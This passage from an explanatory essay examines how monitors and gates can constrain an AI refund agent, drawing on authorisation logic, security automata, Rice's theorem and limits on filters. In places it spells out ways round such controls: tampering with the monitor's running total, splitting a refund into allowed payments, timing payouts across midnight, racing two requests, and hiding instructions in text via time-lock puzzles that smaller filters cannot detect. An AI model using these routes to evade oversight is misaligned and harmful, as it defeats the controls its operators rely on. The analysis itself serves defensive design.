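Appel and Felten add time limits and revocation. A principal can say "if the time is before T, then s", and s no longer follows from that statement after T. They also warn against signing statements that can become false later. "Account 4471 is clean" could become false, so a careful monitor would instead sign "the fraud list of 12:00 does not contain 4471".

Onward delegation is easier to overlook. In Appel and Felten's system, a principal that controls a statement can hand that control to another. If the manager trusts the monitor about clean accounts, the monitor can say that an outside data supplier controls clean(4471), and the supplier's statement then counts as well, even if the manager has never heard of the supplier. To prevent this, Appel and Felten define a stricter relation, "says directly", which holds only if the statement is signed with the principal's own key.

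### Conditions that a good record cannot outweigh

The manager's rule joins its two conditions with "and", so a refund to a flagged account fails however small it is and however well the agent has behaved. Many fraud systems instead add up signals and act when the total passes a threshold. In *The Pre-Action Legitimacy Gap in AI Systems*, Lavi (2026) argues that such scores can't replace hard conditions. Lavi, who writes from DECIMAG, deliberately leaves out any proprietary implementation.

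In Lavi's model, a hard-condition system allows an action a only if every required condition Cᵢ(a) equals 1. A scoring system allows it if

w₁x₁(a) + … + wₘxₘ(a) ≥ θ

where each signal xᵢ lies between 0 and 1 and no weight wᵢ is negative. Suppose the shop gives the agent's good record a weight of 0.5, a small amount 0.3 and a clean account 0.2, with a threshold of 0.75. A small refund to a flagged account, proposed by an agent with a perfect record, scores 0.8 and goes through. (Whether a good record is evidence about the next refund at all is a separate matter.) This is how Lavi proves that the two systems differ: take an action that violates one condition and does well enough on everything else.

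The proof works only if the other signals can reach the threshold without the violated one, and the shop can choose weights that prevent this. If it gives the record 0.35, the amount 0.25 and the clean account 0.4, a refund to a flagged account scores at most 0.6 and always fails. According to Lavi's corollary, no choice of weights guarantees the result "unless the scoring system is transformed into an explicit hard-constraint system". The corollary is true by definition if the new weights count as such a transformation, and false otherwise.

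The condition is still worth writing out for practical reasons. Suppose a colleague later adds a signal for loyal customers with a weight of 0.2 and doesn't change the threshold. The other signals can now reach 0.8, so flagged accounts can pass again, although nobody changed the fraud signal. The weights also work only if the fraud signal drops to 0 for a flagged account. If it gives a doubtful account 0.6, the refund scores 0.84 even before the colleague's change. Readers can see what the shop requires from "and the account must be clean" without having to work it out from a list of weights.

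In Lavi's case study, an online platform disables a user's account because repeated flags, similarity to malicious patterns, high model confidence and past suspicion add up to a score above the threshold. The platform hasn't verified the context, and the cause might be a compromised device or coordinated false reports. If verification were a hard condition, the platform would escalate the case or ask for more information, which seems better. However, the case is hypothetical, and its score includes no signal for verification, so the comparison shows the value of checking the context more than the weakness of adding up signals.

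Hard conditions also have drawbacks. If a shop requires ten of them, and each independently fails for one percent of good refunds, the shop will block 9.6 percent of good refunds. A hard condition may also depend on a score, for instance if the fraud team flags every account that a model rates above 0.7. These difficulties arise in choosing and calibrating the conditions, which Lavi leaves open.

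Authorisation logic is neutral between the two sides. The manager can say "if the score is at least 0.75, then pay(r)", and a proof from that rule is as valid as any other. A good record can outweigh a fraud flag in her shop only if she wrote or accepted a rule that allows it.

### What the record has to tie together

To recheck such a proof, an auditor needs its premises as they were at the time. Wu and colleagues list what a record must bind together before the system may grant authority to act. The table applies the main items to the shop.

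| Item in the record | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The exact action | The agent changes the account number after the check |
| The policy versions | Nobody can tell whether the limit was $200 or $100 |
| The evidence required and the evidence supplied | Nobody notices that the fraud list was missing |
| The context and the time of the decision | The auditor checks the refund against a different day's total |
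| The derivation | The auditor finds "allow" but can't see how it follows |
| The issuer and the period of validity | Someone presents an old or forged record next month |

They divide the policy into two layers. A root policy sets limits that nobody can override in daily operation, and an operational policy can add requirements but not remove any. The shop's root policy might forbid refunds to flagged accounts, while its operational policy for December also requires a photograph of the damage. Each piece of required evidence is labelled valid, unknown, missing, expired or conflicting, and only valid evidence satisfies the requirement. If two fraud lists disagree about account 4471, the refund is therefore blocked, whereas in Appel and Felten's logic the same disagreement could release every refund.

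The record carries a single-use number, which identifies the record but doesn't stop anyone from using the resulting permission twice. To prevent that, the system has to mark the permission as used at the moment someone uses it. Wu and colleagues tested this with a small implementation for financial transfers. In each of 100 trials, 32 processes tried to use the same permission at once, and exactly one succeeded. They present this as a sign that the specification can run, and don't claim that it is secure in deployment.

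Wang, of Ond Holdings, would also record the assumptions behind the agent software's proposal and whether the action crosses an outside boundary, for example by publishing data. His certificate cannot be completed until the outcome is known, so only the part filled in before execution can serve as an authorisation record.

Even a complete record of one policy may omit another. In the logics described above, new premises never destroy an existing proof. If the finance policy permits a refund and a separate fraud policy forbids it, a gate that receives only the finance policy will find a valid proof and pay. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), who also work at Havenlon, build their argument in *Beyond Policy Engines* on a case of this form. They point out that the policy engine made no mistake, since "allow" is the correct answer under the policy it received.

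Their remedy is to fix the list of required sources independently of which policies are loaded. If the fraud policy has expired or was never loaded, a required source is missing and the gate refuses the refund. In Abadi and colleagues' notation, the shop would replace "Manager controls pay(r)" with "Manager ∧ FraudTeam controls pay(r)", so the refund is blocked if the fraud team says nothing. The record must also identify each policy's issuer, revision and digest (a hash of its contents), and link the engine's answer to this exact action. These measures don't help if the list omits a source that should be on it.

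It also doesn't correct a wrong answer from the engine. In one test, Wang and colleagues forced a simulated engine to allow a payment above the limit. Their gate checks the links between the documents and doesn't recalculate the policy, so it was not designed to catch the error. An auditor who reran the policy on the recorded inputs would find it.

They also ran 72 scenarios with two widely used policy engines, Open Policy Agent and Cedar. When a reviewer replayed the 144 resulting records, their gate and a separately written reference program agreed on all of them. In a later review, both programs admitted a payment request that was valid except that a required field had been deleted.

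## What a monitor can enforce when it holds the action first

A proof that the mixer refund is authorised protects the shop only if no refund can go out without such a proof. Computer security researchers have studied gates that can block actions since the 1970s, and their results go further than authorisation logic. A monitor that holds back each action can use what it has already observed to guarantee that certain kinds of harm never happen, whatever the system tries to do.

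Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, set out the conditions for such a gate. He was writing for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The main threat was a user with legitimate access who wrote programs to reach other people's data. Anderson's remedy was the *reference monitor*, which checks every reference that a program makes to another program, to data or to a device against a list of what its user may do. The mechanism that does the checking has to meet three conditions:

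- Nobody can tamper with it.
- The system always invokes it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

The requirement that the monitor be "always invoked" is what Saltzer and Schroeder called "complete mediation" three years later. The monitor has to be small so that its owner can know it works. Anderson didn't think hiring experts to attack a system could establish this. If they find no flaw, he wrote, the system's security is unknown.

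GCOS III, an operating system of the time, met neither condition. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but suspended this check whenever the operating system was acting on the user's behalf. Even if the operating system counted as the reference monitor during those periods, it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many for anyone to test completely. A short script that applies the shop's three rules could meet Anderson's condition on size, but a gate that relies on a large language model presumably could not.

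### Policies and runs

Anderson's conditions describe how to build a gate but not which requirements it can enforce. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider answered that question for monitors that watch a system's steps and halt the system when it is about to break a policy. Such a monitor can use only information from the current run. It can't analyse the program, predict its next steps or find out what it would have done in other circumstances.

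A run is a sequence of steps, which may be finite or infinite. Schneider identifies a system with the set Σ of all the runs it could produce, and a policy P with a test that any such set passes or fails. This definition is very broad, and a halting monitor can enforce P only if P meets three requirements:

1. There is a test p for single runs, and Σ satisfies P exactly when every run in Σ passes p. The monitor observes one run, so the policy has to judge each run on its own.
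2. If a finite run fails p, every continuation of it fails too. The system might stop at any point, so the monitor can't let a violation through in the hope that later steps will repair it.
3. If a run fails p, some finite initial part of it already fails. Otherwise the monitor would never have a moment at which to step in.

Policies that meet all three are *safety properties*, which informally require that some bad thing never happens. "Refunds in one day never exceed $1,000" is an example. Any violation occurs at a particular refund, and nothing afterwards changes the fact that the shop went over the limit.

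A shop might instead require that refunds, minus any money it recovers from customers, not exceed $1,000 at closing. If refunds reach $1,050 and a customer then returns $100, the shop closes within the limit. This rule isn't a safety property, because a later step can repair the violation. A halting monitor can still enforce the stricter rule that refunds alone never exceed $1,000. Schneider points out that enforcing a stricter policy always enforces the weaker one too, but may stop runs that would have complied with the weaker one. At the extreme, a monitor that halts the agent before its first refund enforces every safety property about refunds but prevents all refunds.

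### Three refunds against a daily limit

Schneider describes these monitors as *security automata*. Each automaton has a set of states, one or more starting states, and a rule that gives the next state for each step the system is about to take. If the rule gives no next state, the monitor halts the system before the step happens. One of his examples prohibits a program from sending messages after it has read a file. It has two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and the second has no transition for sending a message.

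The state sums up whatever the policy needs from the past. To keep the numbers small, suppose that the shop's only rule is a limit of $1,000 on the refunds paid in one day. The state is then a single number, *total*, which starts at 0. Two transitions are enough:

- refund(x), if total + x ≤ 1,000: total becomes total + x
- new day: total becomes 0

Suppose that the agent proposes refunds of $400, $350 and $300 on the same day.

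| Proposed refund | Total before | Total if paid | Decision | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | $0 | $400 | Pay | $400 |
| $350 | $400 | $750 | Pay | $750 |
| $300 | $750 | $1,050 | Refuse | $750 |

The third refund, for $300, is the smallest, and the automaton would have allowed it if it had been the first of the day. The automaton refuses it because of the $750 the monitor had already observed, and does so while the money is still in the shop's account. As in Meyman's timing lemma, the check comes after the agent proposes the refund, but the monitor had recorded the $750 before the proposal.

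The proof that the limit holds is easy. The total starts at 0, and each new day resets it to 0. A refund raises it only if the result is at most $1,000, so the total is within the limit after every step. The proof doesn't depend on the agent's intentions, competence or record. A fraudulent agent could choose which refunds to propose, but it couldn't get the total above $1,000.

Each "Pay" in the table authorises a refund only together with a rule from the finance manager, as in the proof for the mixer refund.

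An automaton can also keep track of who has permission to do what. In another of Schneider's examples, principals hold rights to objects, and granting or removing a right is a step like any other. An operation on an object goes ahead only if the principal holds the necessary right, and only a principal with a control right over the object can give others rights to it. In the shop, the monitor might observe the manager giving the agent access to the refund tool on 1 December and withdrawing it on the 31st, and let refunds through only between these two events. The monitor still relies on the manager's permission, which is one of the things it observes.

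### Dropping actions and adding them

Schneider's monitor halts the agent at the third refund. If a fourth customer has a valid claim for $200, she gets nothing that day, although her refund would bring the total to only $950. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) studies monitors with other options. A *truncation automaton*, like Schneider's monitor, can only halt the system. A *suppression automaton* can also drop a single action and let the system continue, so it would drop the $300 refund and allow the $200 one. An *insertion automaton* can halt the system or add actions of its own. An *edit automaton* can do all of these.

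A monitor can be judged by two standards. It is *sound* if everything it releases complies with the policy, and *transparent* if it preserves the meaning of runs that already comply. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a monitor that never releases anything is sound for any policy that permits doing nothing.

How much the extra powers add depends on how strictly we read "preserves the meaning". On the strictest reading, the monitor must release each action of a compliant run before it considers the next. Ligatti and colleagues prove that, if the system can take its actions in any order, truncation, suppression and insertion automata can then all enforce exactly the safety properties. For example, the monitor cannot enforce a rule that every refund must have a matching entry in the accounts if the agent makes the entry after the refund. If the monitor releases the refund, the agent may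 stop before making the entry. If it holds the refund back and the agent then makes the entry, it has interfered with a compliant run.

On a looser reading, the monitor's output only has to be equivalent to the original run by the time the run ends. An edit automaton could then enforce a rule that isn't a safety property by holding the refund until the agent submits the entry, then releasing both. If the agent never submits the entry, the automaton never releases the refund.

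But the method works only if the agent can write the entry before the refund goes through. If the entry must include the payment service's confirmation number, neither step can happen first. Ligatti and colleagues therefore recommend the strict standard for interactive programs, where an action has to return a value before the program can continue. AI agents often work this way, reading the result of one tool call before choosing the next, so the looser standard may help less with them than the theory suggests.

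Adding actions can also be useful. In one of the paper's examples, a passenger on a San Francisco cable car must show her ticket before or after boarding, and showing it twice does no harm. If she boards without having shown it, an insertion automaton can add the missing step immediately. Similarly, if the shop must notify every customer who gets a refund, its monitor could send the notice just before the payment, provided occasional duplicates are acceptable.

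A monitor that adds actions, such as sending notices or paying refunds, needs permission to do so, and the manager's decision to let it block refunds doesn't include that permission. The monitor also needs the means to act, and Ligatti and colleagues note that it may be unable to insert an action that depends on a password or secret key it doesn't have.

Knowledge about the system can also extend what a monitor can enforce. If the payment service always makes the accounts entry itself after paying a refund, a monitor that can only halt the agent may safely release the refund, because the missing entry is certain to follow. The paper proves a general result of this kind for systems that can't produce every sequence of actions. One of its examples is a set of programs modified in advance to close all open files before they exit.

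Schneider also shows that several monitors in a row enforce all their policies together, so the shop could give each rule its own automaton. But when the monitors drop refunds and carry on, the monitor for the daily total may count a refund that the fraud monitor then drops, leaving the total too high for the rest of the day.

### Events that a monitor can observe but not prevent

So far we have assumed that the monitor can stop any step it observes. Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012) drop this assumption in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*. They divide actions into *controllable* ones, which the monitor can prevent, and *only observable* ones, which it can't. A clock tick, for example, is only observable, since a monitor can't stop time.

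Two of their examples show the difference this makes. One policy says that after a failure nobody may log in for at least three units of time. The monitor can't prevent the failure, but it can observe it, count the ticks and block every login until enough time has passed, so it can enforce the policy. The other policy says that a delivery must follow every request within three units of time. After a request and three ticks, the system still complies, because the delivery may still come before the next tick. If a fourth tick comes first, it breaks the policy, and the monitor can't enforce the policy because it can't stop the tick.

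Both policies are safety properties, so Schneider's three requirements are necessary but not sufficient. He had noticed this with deadlines. A monitor can't enforce a maximum wait in seconds, but it can enforce one counted in the system's own steps, because halting the system stops the count.

Basin and colleagues replace his result with an exact one. A monitor can enforce a policy if and only if three conditions hold. First, doing nothing complies with the policy. Second, a program can always work out whether a finite run still has a compliant continuation. Third, every run that violates the policy has a point, either at the very start or just after a controllable action, from which no continuation complies.

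Customers can also get their money back through a chargeback, in which their bank takes it from the shop. The shop's monitor may detect a chargeback at once, but it can't block one. Suppose refunds and chargebacks together may not exceed $1,000 a day. After refunds of $400 and $350, a chargeback of $300 breaks this rule. To rule that out, a monitor would have had to refuse refunds that might have turned out to be fine.

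The manager has at least two ways round this. She could reword the rule so that it limits only what the gate controls, for example "pay no refund that would bring the combined total above $1,000". The chargeback may still take the total to $1,050, but the agent then pays nothing more that day. Or, if she knows chargebacks never exceed $200 a day, she could cap refunds at $800. The combined total then stays within $1,000, but on days without chargebacks the shop turns away refunds it could have paid. In Ligatti and colleagues' terms, this monitor is sound but not transparent.

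A monitor may hold some of an agent's actions for approval and only receive copies of others. If it holds a shop agent's refunds but the agent's chat messages go straight to customers, the shop can enforce a limit on what the agent pays but not on what it promises.

### Requirements beyond the reach of a gate

"Every customer with a valid claim eventually gets a refund" is a *liveness property*, which roughly means that something good must eventually happen. Any finite run can still go on to satisfy it, however long the customer has waited, so a halting monitor can never detect a violation. Halting the agent would also prevent it from issuing any refunds still owed.

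Schneider gives an example from electronic commerce. Once a customer has paid for a service, an automaton can forbid the provider to do anything except deliver it. But the provider can stop acting altogether, and the automaton can't make it deliver. Setting a deadline turns the requirement into a safety property, but the automaton can't stop time from passing, as in the request policy above. If the shop has promised to pay every valid claim within three days, its monitor can warn the manager on the second day, but somebody has to act on the warning. Requirements to block actions can also conflict with requirements to complete them, since a gate that fails closed for long enough makes the shop break its promise.

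A different limit affects policies that compare several runs. Suppose the shop doesn't want customers to find out whether the fraud team has flagged them. The agent writes to the owner of account 4471, which is flagged, that the refund "will take a few days". Whether this leaks the flag depends on what the agent would have written if the account had been clean. The message tells the customer nothing about the fraud list if everyone gets it, but reveals the flag if only flagged customers do. The trace is identical in both cases, since it contains only the run that took place. A rule that the agent must treat customers alike whatever their names also compares runs.

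Schneider supports this with an argument about sets of runs. In a system that can produce every possible run, each message occurs with both flagged and clean accounts, so it reveals nothing about the flag. Removing the runs in which customers with clean accounts get the message about a few days makes that message reveal the flag, even though every remaining run was in the original set. If the policy could be checked one run at a time, removing runs could not violate it.

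A monitor can still enforce a stricter safety property, such as the rule against sending messages after reading a file. If the agent can't send messages after reading the fraud list, it can't reveal the list's contents in a message, but it also can't contact customers with clean accounts.

### What the guarantee assumes

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, apply the argument to AI agents that change while they work, for instance by acquiring new tools. The user sets a ceiling B on the effects that the agent may have. At time t the agent has some active authority Pₜ within that ceiling. Write Req(a) for the effects that the monitor takes action a to involve, and Eff(a) for the effects it actually has. The monitor admits a only if Req(a) lies within Pₜ, so

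Eff(a) ⊆ Req(a) ⊆ Pₜ ⊆ B

and no change in the agent can take its effects beyond the ceiling. As with the proof for the daily limit, the reasoning is short and nearly everything depends on the assumptions. Eff(a) ⊆ Req(a), for example, fails if the payment service adds a $30 voucher to every refund and the monitor doesn't know about it. Zhang and Zhang also state that their theorem doesn't show that an action serves the user's intent.

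Complete mediation has to cover everything that the rule counts, including actions people take without the agent. If a colleague pays a $300 refund by hand through the payment service's administration page, the monitor's total will be $300 too low, and its later decisions may be wrong even though the agent has never bypassed it. The monitor must also handle one proposal at a time, as the automaton does. If the total is $750 and two refunds of $200 arrive together, two copies of the monitor might each read $750 and approve, and the shop would have paid $1,150.

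The monitor must also be tamper-proof. If the agent can write to the variable *total*, it can set *total* to 0 after the second refund, and the monitor will allow the $300 refund. Schneider therefore requires that the system be unable to alter the automaton's state or transitions. Anderson adds requirements that no reference monitor can meet by itself. The system has to identify its users correctly, and the hardware and communication lines have to be sound. Someone who has stolen the manager's password can grant the agent new rights, and the monitor will record the grant as valid.

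The policy must also be correct, and none of Anderson's three conditions helps with that. Cassar observes that whoever writes an edit automaton directly has to work out how to enforce a requirement as well as what the requirement is. He instead generates suppression monitors automatically from logical formulas, and proves that they are sound and transparent. This removes one source of mistakes, but the formula can still fail to express what its author wanted. The shop's automaton, for example, resets its total to 0 at midnight. A hijacked agent could pay out $1,000 at 11:55 p.m. and another $1,000 at 12:05 a.m. while complying with the rule as the manager wrote it.

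## What a monitor cannot decide

The proof that refunds stay within the daily limit works because a gate holds back each refund and checks it. The finance manager might prefer to examine the agent's program once, before installing it, and then let it run freely. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved a theorem that rules out any general method for doing this. McCann extends the theorem to argue that monitors and filters cannot govern what AI systems do.

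### Rice's theorem

Number all the programs in a general-purpose language 0, 1, 2 and so on. Write φᵢ for the function that program i computes, meaning its result for every possible input, where "runs forever" counts as a result. Let Q be a property that some of these functions have and others lack, which makes it *non-trivial*. Q is also *extensional*, because it depends only on what a program does. Two programs that always behave alike either both have Q or both lack it, however differently their authors wrote them. Rice's theorem states that for every such Q the set

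{i : φᵢ has Q}

is undecidable. In plain words, no algorithm can take any program whatever, always finish, and always answer correctly whether the program's behaviour has the property.

McCann applies this to AI systems by counting a program's effects as part of its result, so φᵢ gives an output and a list of effects for each input. Always complying with the shop's payment policy is then an extensional property, and it is non-trivial because some programs comply and others don't. So no algorithm returns "allow" for exactly the compliant programs.

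The reason is easiest to see from a program that someone has written to defeat the checker. Suppose the manager had a perfect checker for her $200 limit. Take any program M and any input w, and write a new program that does the following:

1. Simulate M on w, without letting the simulation make any payments.
2. If M stops, pay $500 to account 4471.

The new program breaks the limit if and only if M stops on w, so we could use the checker's verdict to tell whether M stops. But Alan Turing had already shown that no algorithm can tell whether a program stops for every program. If one could, we could write a program G that reads another program's code, uses the algorithm to find out whether that program stops when given its own code, and then does the opposite. If we gave G its own code, the algorithm's answer would be wrong.

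*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives a more concrete example. A program goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards, looking for one that is not the sum of two primes, and takes a forbidden action only if it finds one. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have been unable to settle for almost three centuries. The program passed all of Pérez-Acle's tests, which ran for between ten and a million steps.

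### The program and the held refund

McCann draws three conclusions from the theorem. No static analysis tool (one that examines a program before it runs) can determine in general whether a program will violate a policy. No runtime monitor can determine in general whether a program's next action will violate one, and no content filter can determine in general whether an output breaks a semantic constraint.

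The conclusion about static analysis follows. The one about monitors is true if the monitor has to predict the next action, because the program might calculate for years before it acts, or never act. But a gating monitor waits until the agent proposes to pay $120 to account 4471 and then compares that proposal with the policy, so it doesn't need to predict anything. Rice's theorem concerns everything an arbitrary program might ever do, whereas the proposal is one finite item, and comparing 120 with 200 is equally easy whatever program produced the 120.

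The conclusion about filters doesn't follow from Rice's theorem either, since an output is usually a piece of text and not a program. McCann accepts that filters avoid the theorem by checking outputs one at a time, but objects that nobody can formally specify properties such as "harmful" or "contains private information" for ordinary language. This difficulty is serious, but it involves a different sense of "semantic". In discussions of Rice's theorem, a semantic property concerns a program's behaviour and not its code, and it can be precise, like "never pays more than $200". Whether an email contains private information is semantic in the everyday sense that it depends on what the words mean. Holding the action back removes the difficulty raised by Rice's theorem, but the property still has to be specified, even for a one-line email.

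Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, finds the same boundary for gates on AI agents' tool calls. A gate that never interferes with compliant behaviour can enforce a policy if and only if the policy is a safety property and an algorithm can decide whether any finite history still complies. In Ray's example of an assistant that sends emails and makes payments, a daily cap for each recipient meets this condition, as does a rule that the assistant sends nothing after the user withdraws access. A ban on emailing personal data to unapproved recipients meets it only if the gate can reliably recognise personal data, and Ray assumes that in practice a fallible judge does this. Existing software can check precise rules. *VIGIL* (2026) describes a monitor that turns each decision about an agent's recorded tool calls into a single query for an automated constraint solver.

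Rice's theorem does apply to a held action if the action is to run a program. Suppose the refund agent writes a script to handle the morning's claims and asks to run it. The script is finite and fully specified, but no algorithm can determine in general what a script will do when it runs. Letting the script reach the payment service only through the gate avoids this problem, because the gate can then check each refund the script proposes.

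Real computers have limited memory and time, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them, but this is not much help. Pérez-Acle proves that a time limit makes every requirement decidable, but also that a checker that is always right must run for nearly the whole time limit on some programs. McCann similarly points out that the number of possible runs grows exponentially with their length. An agent that chooses among ten possible calls at each of twenty steps has 10²⁰ possible runs.

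### Refusing whatever the check cannot clear

McCann writes that no check on whole programs can be perfect, so each one must miss some violations, reject some compliant programs, or both. He adds that combining such checks can make the remaining risk small but never zero. The first claim is right, but the second doesn't follow from Rice's theorem, because the manager can choose a check that errs only by rejecting compliant programs. Suppose the shop's programs use a language in which only one instruction can reach the payment service. If she rejected every program containing that instruction, no program that passed could make a bad payment, but she would also reject every program that makes good ones.

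Less drastic checks have the same structure. Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006), consider the policy that a program must eventually stop. A checker could run the program for 100 steps and accept it only if it has stopped by then. Every accepted program complies, but the checker wrongly rejects a program that stops at step 101.

Better checks can reduce wrongful refusals but can't eliminate them. Pérez-Acle proves that any rulebook that clears only compliant programs, and backs each clearance with evidence a machine can verify, leaves out some compliant program that is only about as long as the rulebook itself. Adding a rule for this program produces a longer rulebook, which leaves out another compliant program.

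How much this matters depends on which programs the shop needs. In Pérez-Acle's simulations with 2.2 million random programs, the hard cases were rare, and he concludes that they are the work of adversaries and not typical. That is only moderately reassuring, since an agent's scripts are not random programs and an adversary may have influenced them. More usefully, he suggests that a gatekeeper needs only a checkable list that contains every program it must allow and none that it must refuse, not a correct classification of every program. It may allow or refuse any other program. If the shop needs only four refund scripts and its staff have verified them, a list of those four is enough.

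### Before the run, during it, or by changing the program

Hamlen and colleagues compare three ways of enforcing a policy on a program. Static analysis accepts or rejects the program before it runs. An execution monitor, the kind Schneider studied, intervenes while the program runs. A program rewriter changes the program beforehand so that it can't violate the policy, but must keep the behaviour of compliant programs equivalent to the original.

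| Method | What it can enforce | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | Exactly the decidable policies | The program stops within 100 steps |
| Execution monitor | At most the policies for which an algorithm can detect every violating program in finite time | The program never overwrites the part of the disk that starts the computer |
| Program rewriting | Most decidable policies, and some that neither of the other methods can enforce | The program behaves as if a secret file did not exist |

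The class in the monitor's row is called *co-recursively enumerable*, or coRE. An algorithm can expose any violator by checking longer and longer runs until it finds the violation, but it may search forever if the program complies. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide in advance whether an arbitrary program will ever overwrite the start-up area. A monitor can still enforce the ban, because it only has to act when the program is about to write there. So a monitor can enforce some policies that are undecidable for programs.

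However, not every policy in the class is enforceable. Hamlen and colleagues describe a service that lends a resource to a program and cannot take it back. The program later announces that it has finished, which is supposed to guarantee that it will never use the resource again, and the service lends the resource to another program. A monitor can detect if the first program uses the resource again, but by then two programs are using it at once. To prevent this, the monitor would have to determine, at the time of the announcement, what the first program will do for the rest of its run. In the shop, the agent might report that it has finished with an order so that a colleague can refund the customer by hand. If the gate can still block the agent's payments on that order, it can wait until the agent attempts one. If the agent already has a voucher code that nobody can cancel, the gate would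 have to predict whether the agent will send it.

The secret file in the table's last row raises the same difficulty as the shop's fraud list, since a single run doesn't show whether a secret has leaked. Pérez-Acle proves that no algorithm can always confirm compliance with this kind of confidentiality, and that none can always confirm a violation. A rewriter avoids the question by changing the program, here so that any directory listing it requests leaves out the secret file. This prevents the program from reacting to the file, and doesn't change its behaviour if it would have ignored the file anyway.

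The shop could do something similar without altering the language model by removing the fraud flag from the customer record before the agent reads it. Nobody would then have to judge whether a message leaks the flag. The protection ends when the gate refuses a refund, because the agent may tell the customer about the refusal and the customer may guess the reason.

### Checking the request instead of the program

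McCann's own remedy is to separate computation from effect. A program may calculate anything it likes, but it has no instructions for acting on the outside world. It can only produce a structured request, which a separate runtime examines and then carries out or refuses. McCann (2026), in *Intent-Driven Computing*, builds a programming language on this principle. He calls each request an "intent" and gives it four parts:

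i = (action, target, parameters, context)

A function G takes the policy P, the request i and the current context c, and returns a decision and a record of it:

G(P, i, c) = (d, r), where d is allow, deny or escalate

G always reaches a decision because the policy consists of finitely many rules, each of which finishes on any finite request. McCann concedes that this is trivially true. His contribution is a language in which effects can occur only through G. He has verified that property with a proof assistant, but the guarantee still depends on the operating system, the hardware and several other components.

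Rice's theorem is therefore no reason to prefer McCann's boundary to a gating monitor. Both avoid the theorem by judging requests as they arrive rather than the program that produces them, though McCann's design adds complete mediation. McCann describes this as a shift from semantic properties of programs to syntactic properties of requests, which a gate can determine from the request and the recorded context.

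The request for the cracked mixer would be to refund $120 to account 4471 for a particular order. A gate with the shop's records can check some things about this request but not others.

| Question about the refund | Can the gate decide it? |
|---|---|
| Is the amount within $200? | Yes, from the request |
| Does today's total stay within $5,000? | Yes, with the running total |
| Is account 4471 on the fraud list? | Yes, with the current list |
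| Is this agent allowed to issue refunds? | Yes, with the list of permissions |
| Did this customer buy a mixer? | Yes, if the gate can read the orders |
| Did the mixer arrive broken, or did the customer drop it? | No |
| Does the customer deserve the full $120? | No |

The manager could try to let the gate check the last two questions by adding a yes-or-no field to the request, labelled "damage confirmed". The gate can check that the field contains "yes", but somebody still has to decide what to write in it. If the agent fills it in, the gate can confirm that the agent has made the judgement but not that the judgement is right.

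McCann tested his language on a refund agent with 200 simulated claims. The runtime allowed 423 of the agent's 847 requests, denied 312 and passed 112 to a human. Reasons for denial included amounts over the limit and attempts to read customer records without permission. He then replayed the requests with the refund limit raised from $500 to $1,000, and 89 of the denied ones would have gone through. These figures show that the gate can apply a policy and that a manager can estimate the effect of changing it. They don't include how many of the claims were genuine, so they can't show whether the right customers got their money.

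McCann also acknowledges that a program can carry out a harmful plan if each of its steps is authorised. The agent might refund $600 on the $120 mixer in five payments of $120, each of which would satisfy the shop's three rules. The manager can stop this plan with a rule that refunds on an order may not exceed its price, which is as easy to check as the others, but only if she thinks of the rule beforehand.

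### A small monitor over a large model

If precise rules can't settle whether a refund is deserved, the shop might use a second language model to screen what customers write and what the agent replies. To save money, it would probably choose a smaller model than the agent itself. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that such filters are also limited by how much computation they can use. This limit applies even to decidable questions.

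Their main theorem is about filters on prompts, the texts that a model receives. Suppose innocent prompts vary widely and the filter has to let nearly all of them through. Then, for some model, there is a way to write malicious prompts that make it produce harmful output and that no filter running much faster than the model can distinguish from innocent ones.

The construction relies on a *time-lock puzzle*, which is quick to set but slow to solve. The setter multiplies two secret primes to get n, picks a number r, and asks for the result of starting with r and squaring t times, keeping only the remainder after division by n each time. With n = 77, r = 2 and t = 10, a solver has to do ten squarings to get the answer, 16. The setter knows that 77 = 7 × 11 and can take a shortcut. She calculates (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, finds that 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, and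 gets 2⁴ = 16. With primes hundreds of digits long and t in the billions, the setter still finishes quickly, and cryptographers believe, but have not proved, that nobody else can avoid the squarings.

An attacker encrypts a harmful instruction so that solving a puzzle unlocks it. She then hides the puzzle and the encrypted text in an ordinary-looking message, which she writes with a program that generates text. Such a program normally makes many random choices, for example between "cracked" and "broken", but she lets the hidden data determine them. The data look random, so the choices do too. The model that receives the message recovers the data from the words, solves the puzzle and follows the instruction. A filter that doesn't have time to solve the puzzle can't detect that the message contains one.

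Ball and colleagues admit that the model in their proof may be contrived, since it has to look for hidden puzzles and follow the instructions it finds in them. They also prove versions that defeat any filter running in polynomial time, the usual theoretical standard for feasible computation, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. These versions need only standard encryption, but the model has to share a secret key with the attacker or hold the private half of a published key. Their theorem about filters on outputs also covers filters that run for longer than the model, but it depends on a specially constructed measure of harm, under which a text is harmful because of what its hidden puzzle contains.

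The results show that no small filter can be guaranteed to work for every larger model. They don't show whether today's models obey puzzles hidden in prompts, or how often a small monitor misses an ordinary attack. Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe. This goes further than their theorems, because the shop can change what the filter has to do. The main theorem assumes that innocent prompts vary enough to hide a puzzle. If customers choose from twelve reasons on a menu instead of writing a message, there is no room for a puzzle, but the shop also loses any explanation an honest customer would have given.

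The theorems also do not affect a gate that checks a requested payment against a precise rule, and this check takes the same effort however large the model is. If the hidden instruction is to pay $900, the gate refuses the payment without detecting the instruction. But the gate allows a $190 payment to an accomplice with a clean account, even if the hidden instruction is to believe a false claim and make that payment, because the request meets all three of the shop's rules.

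## What a monitor cannot see, and what changes after it has looked

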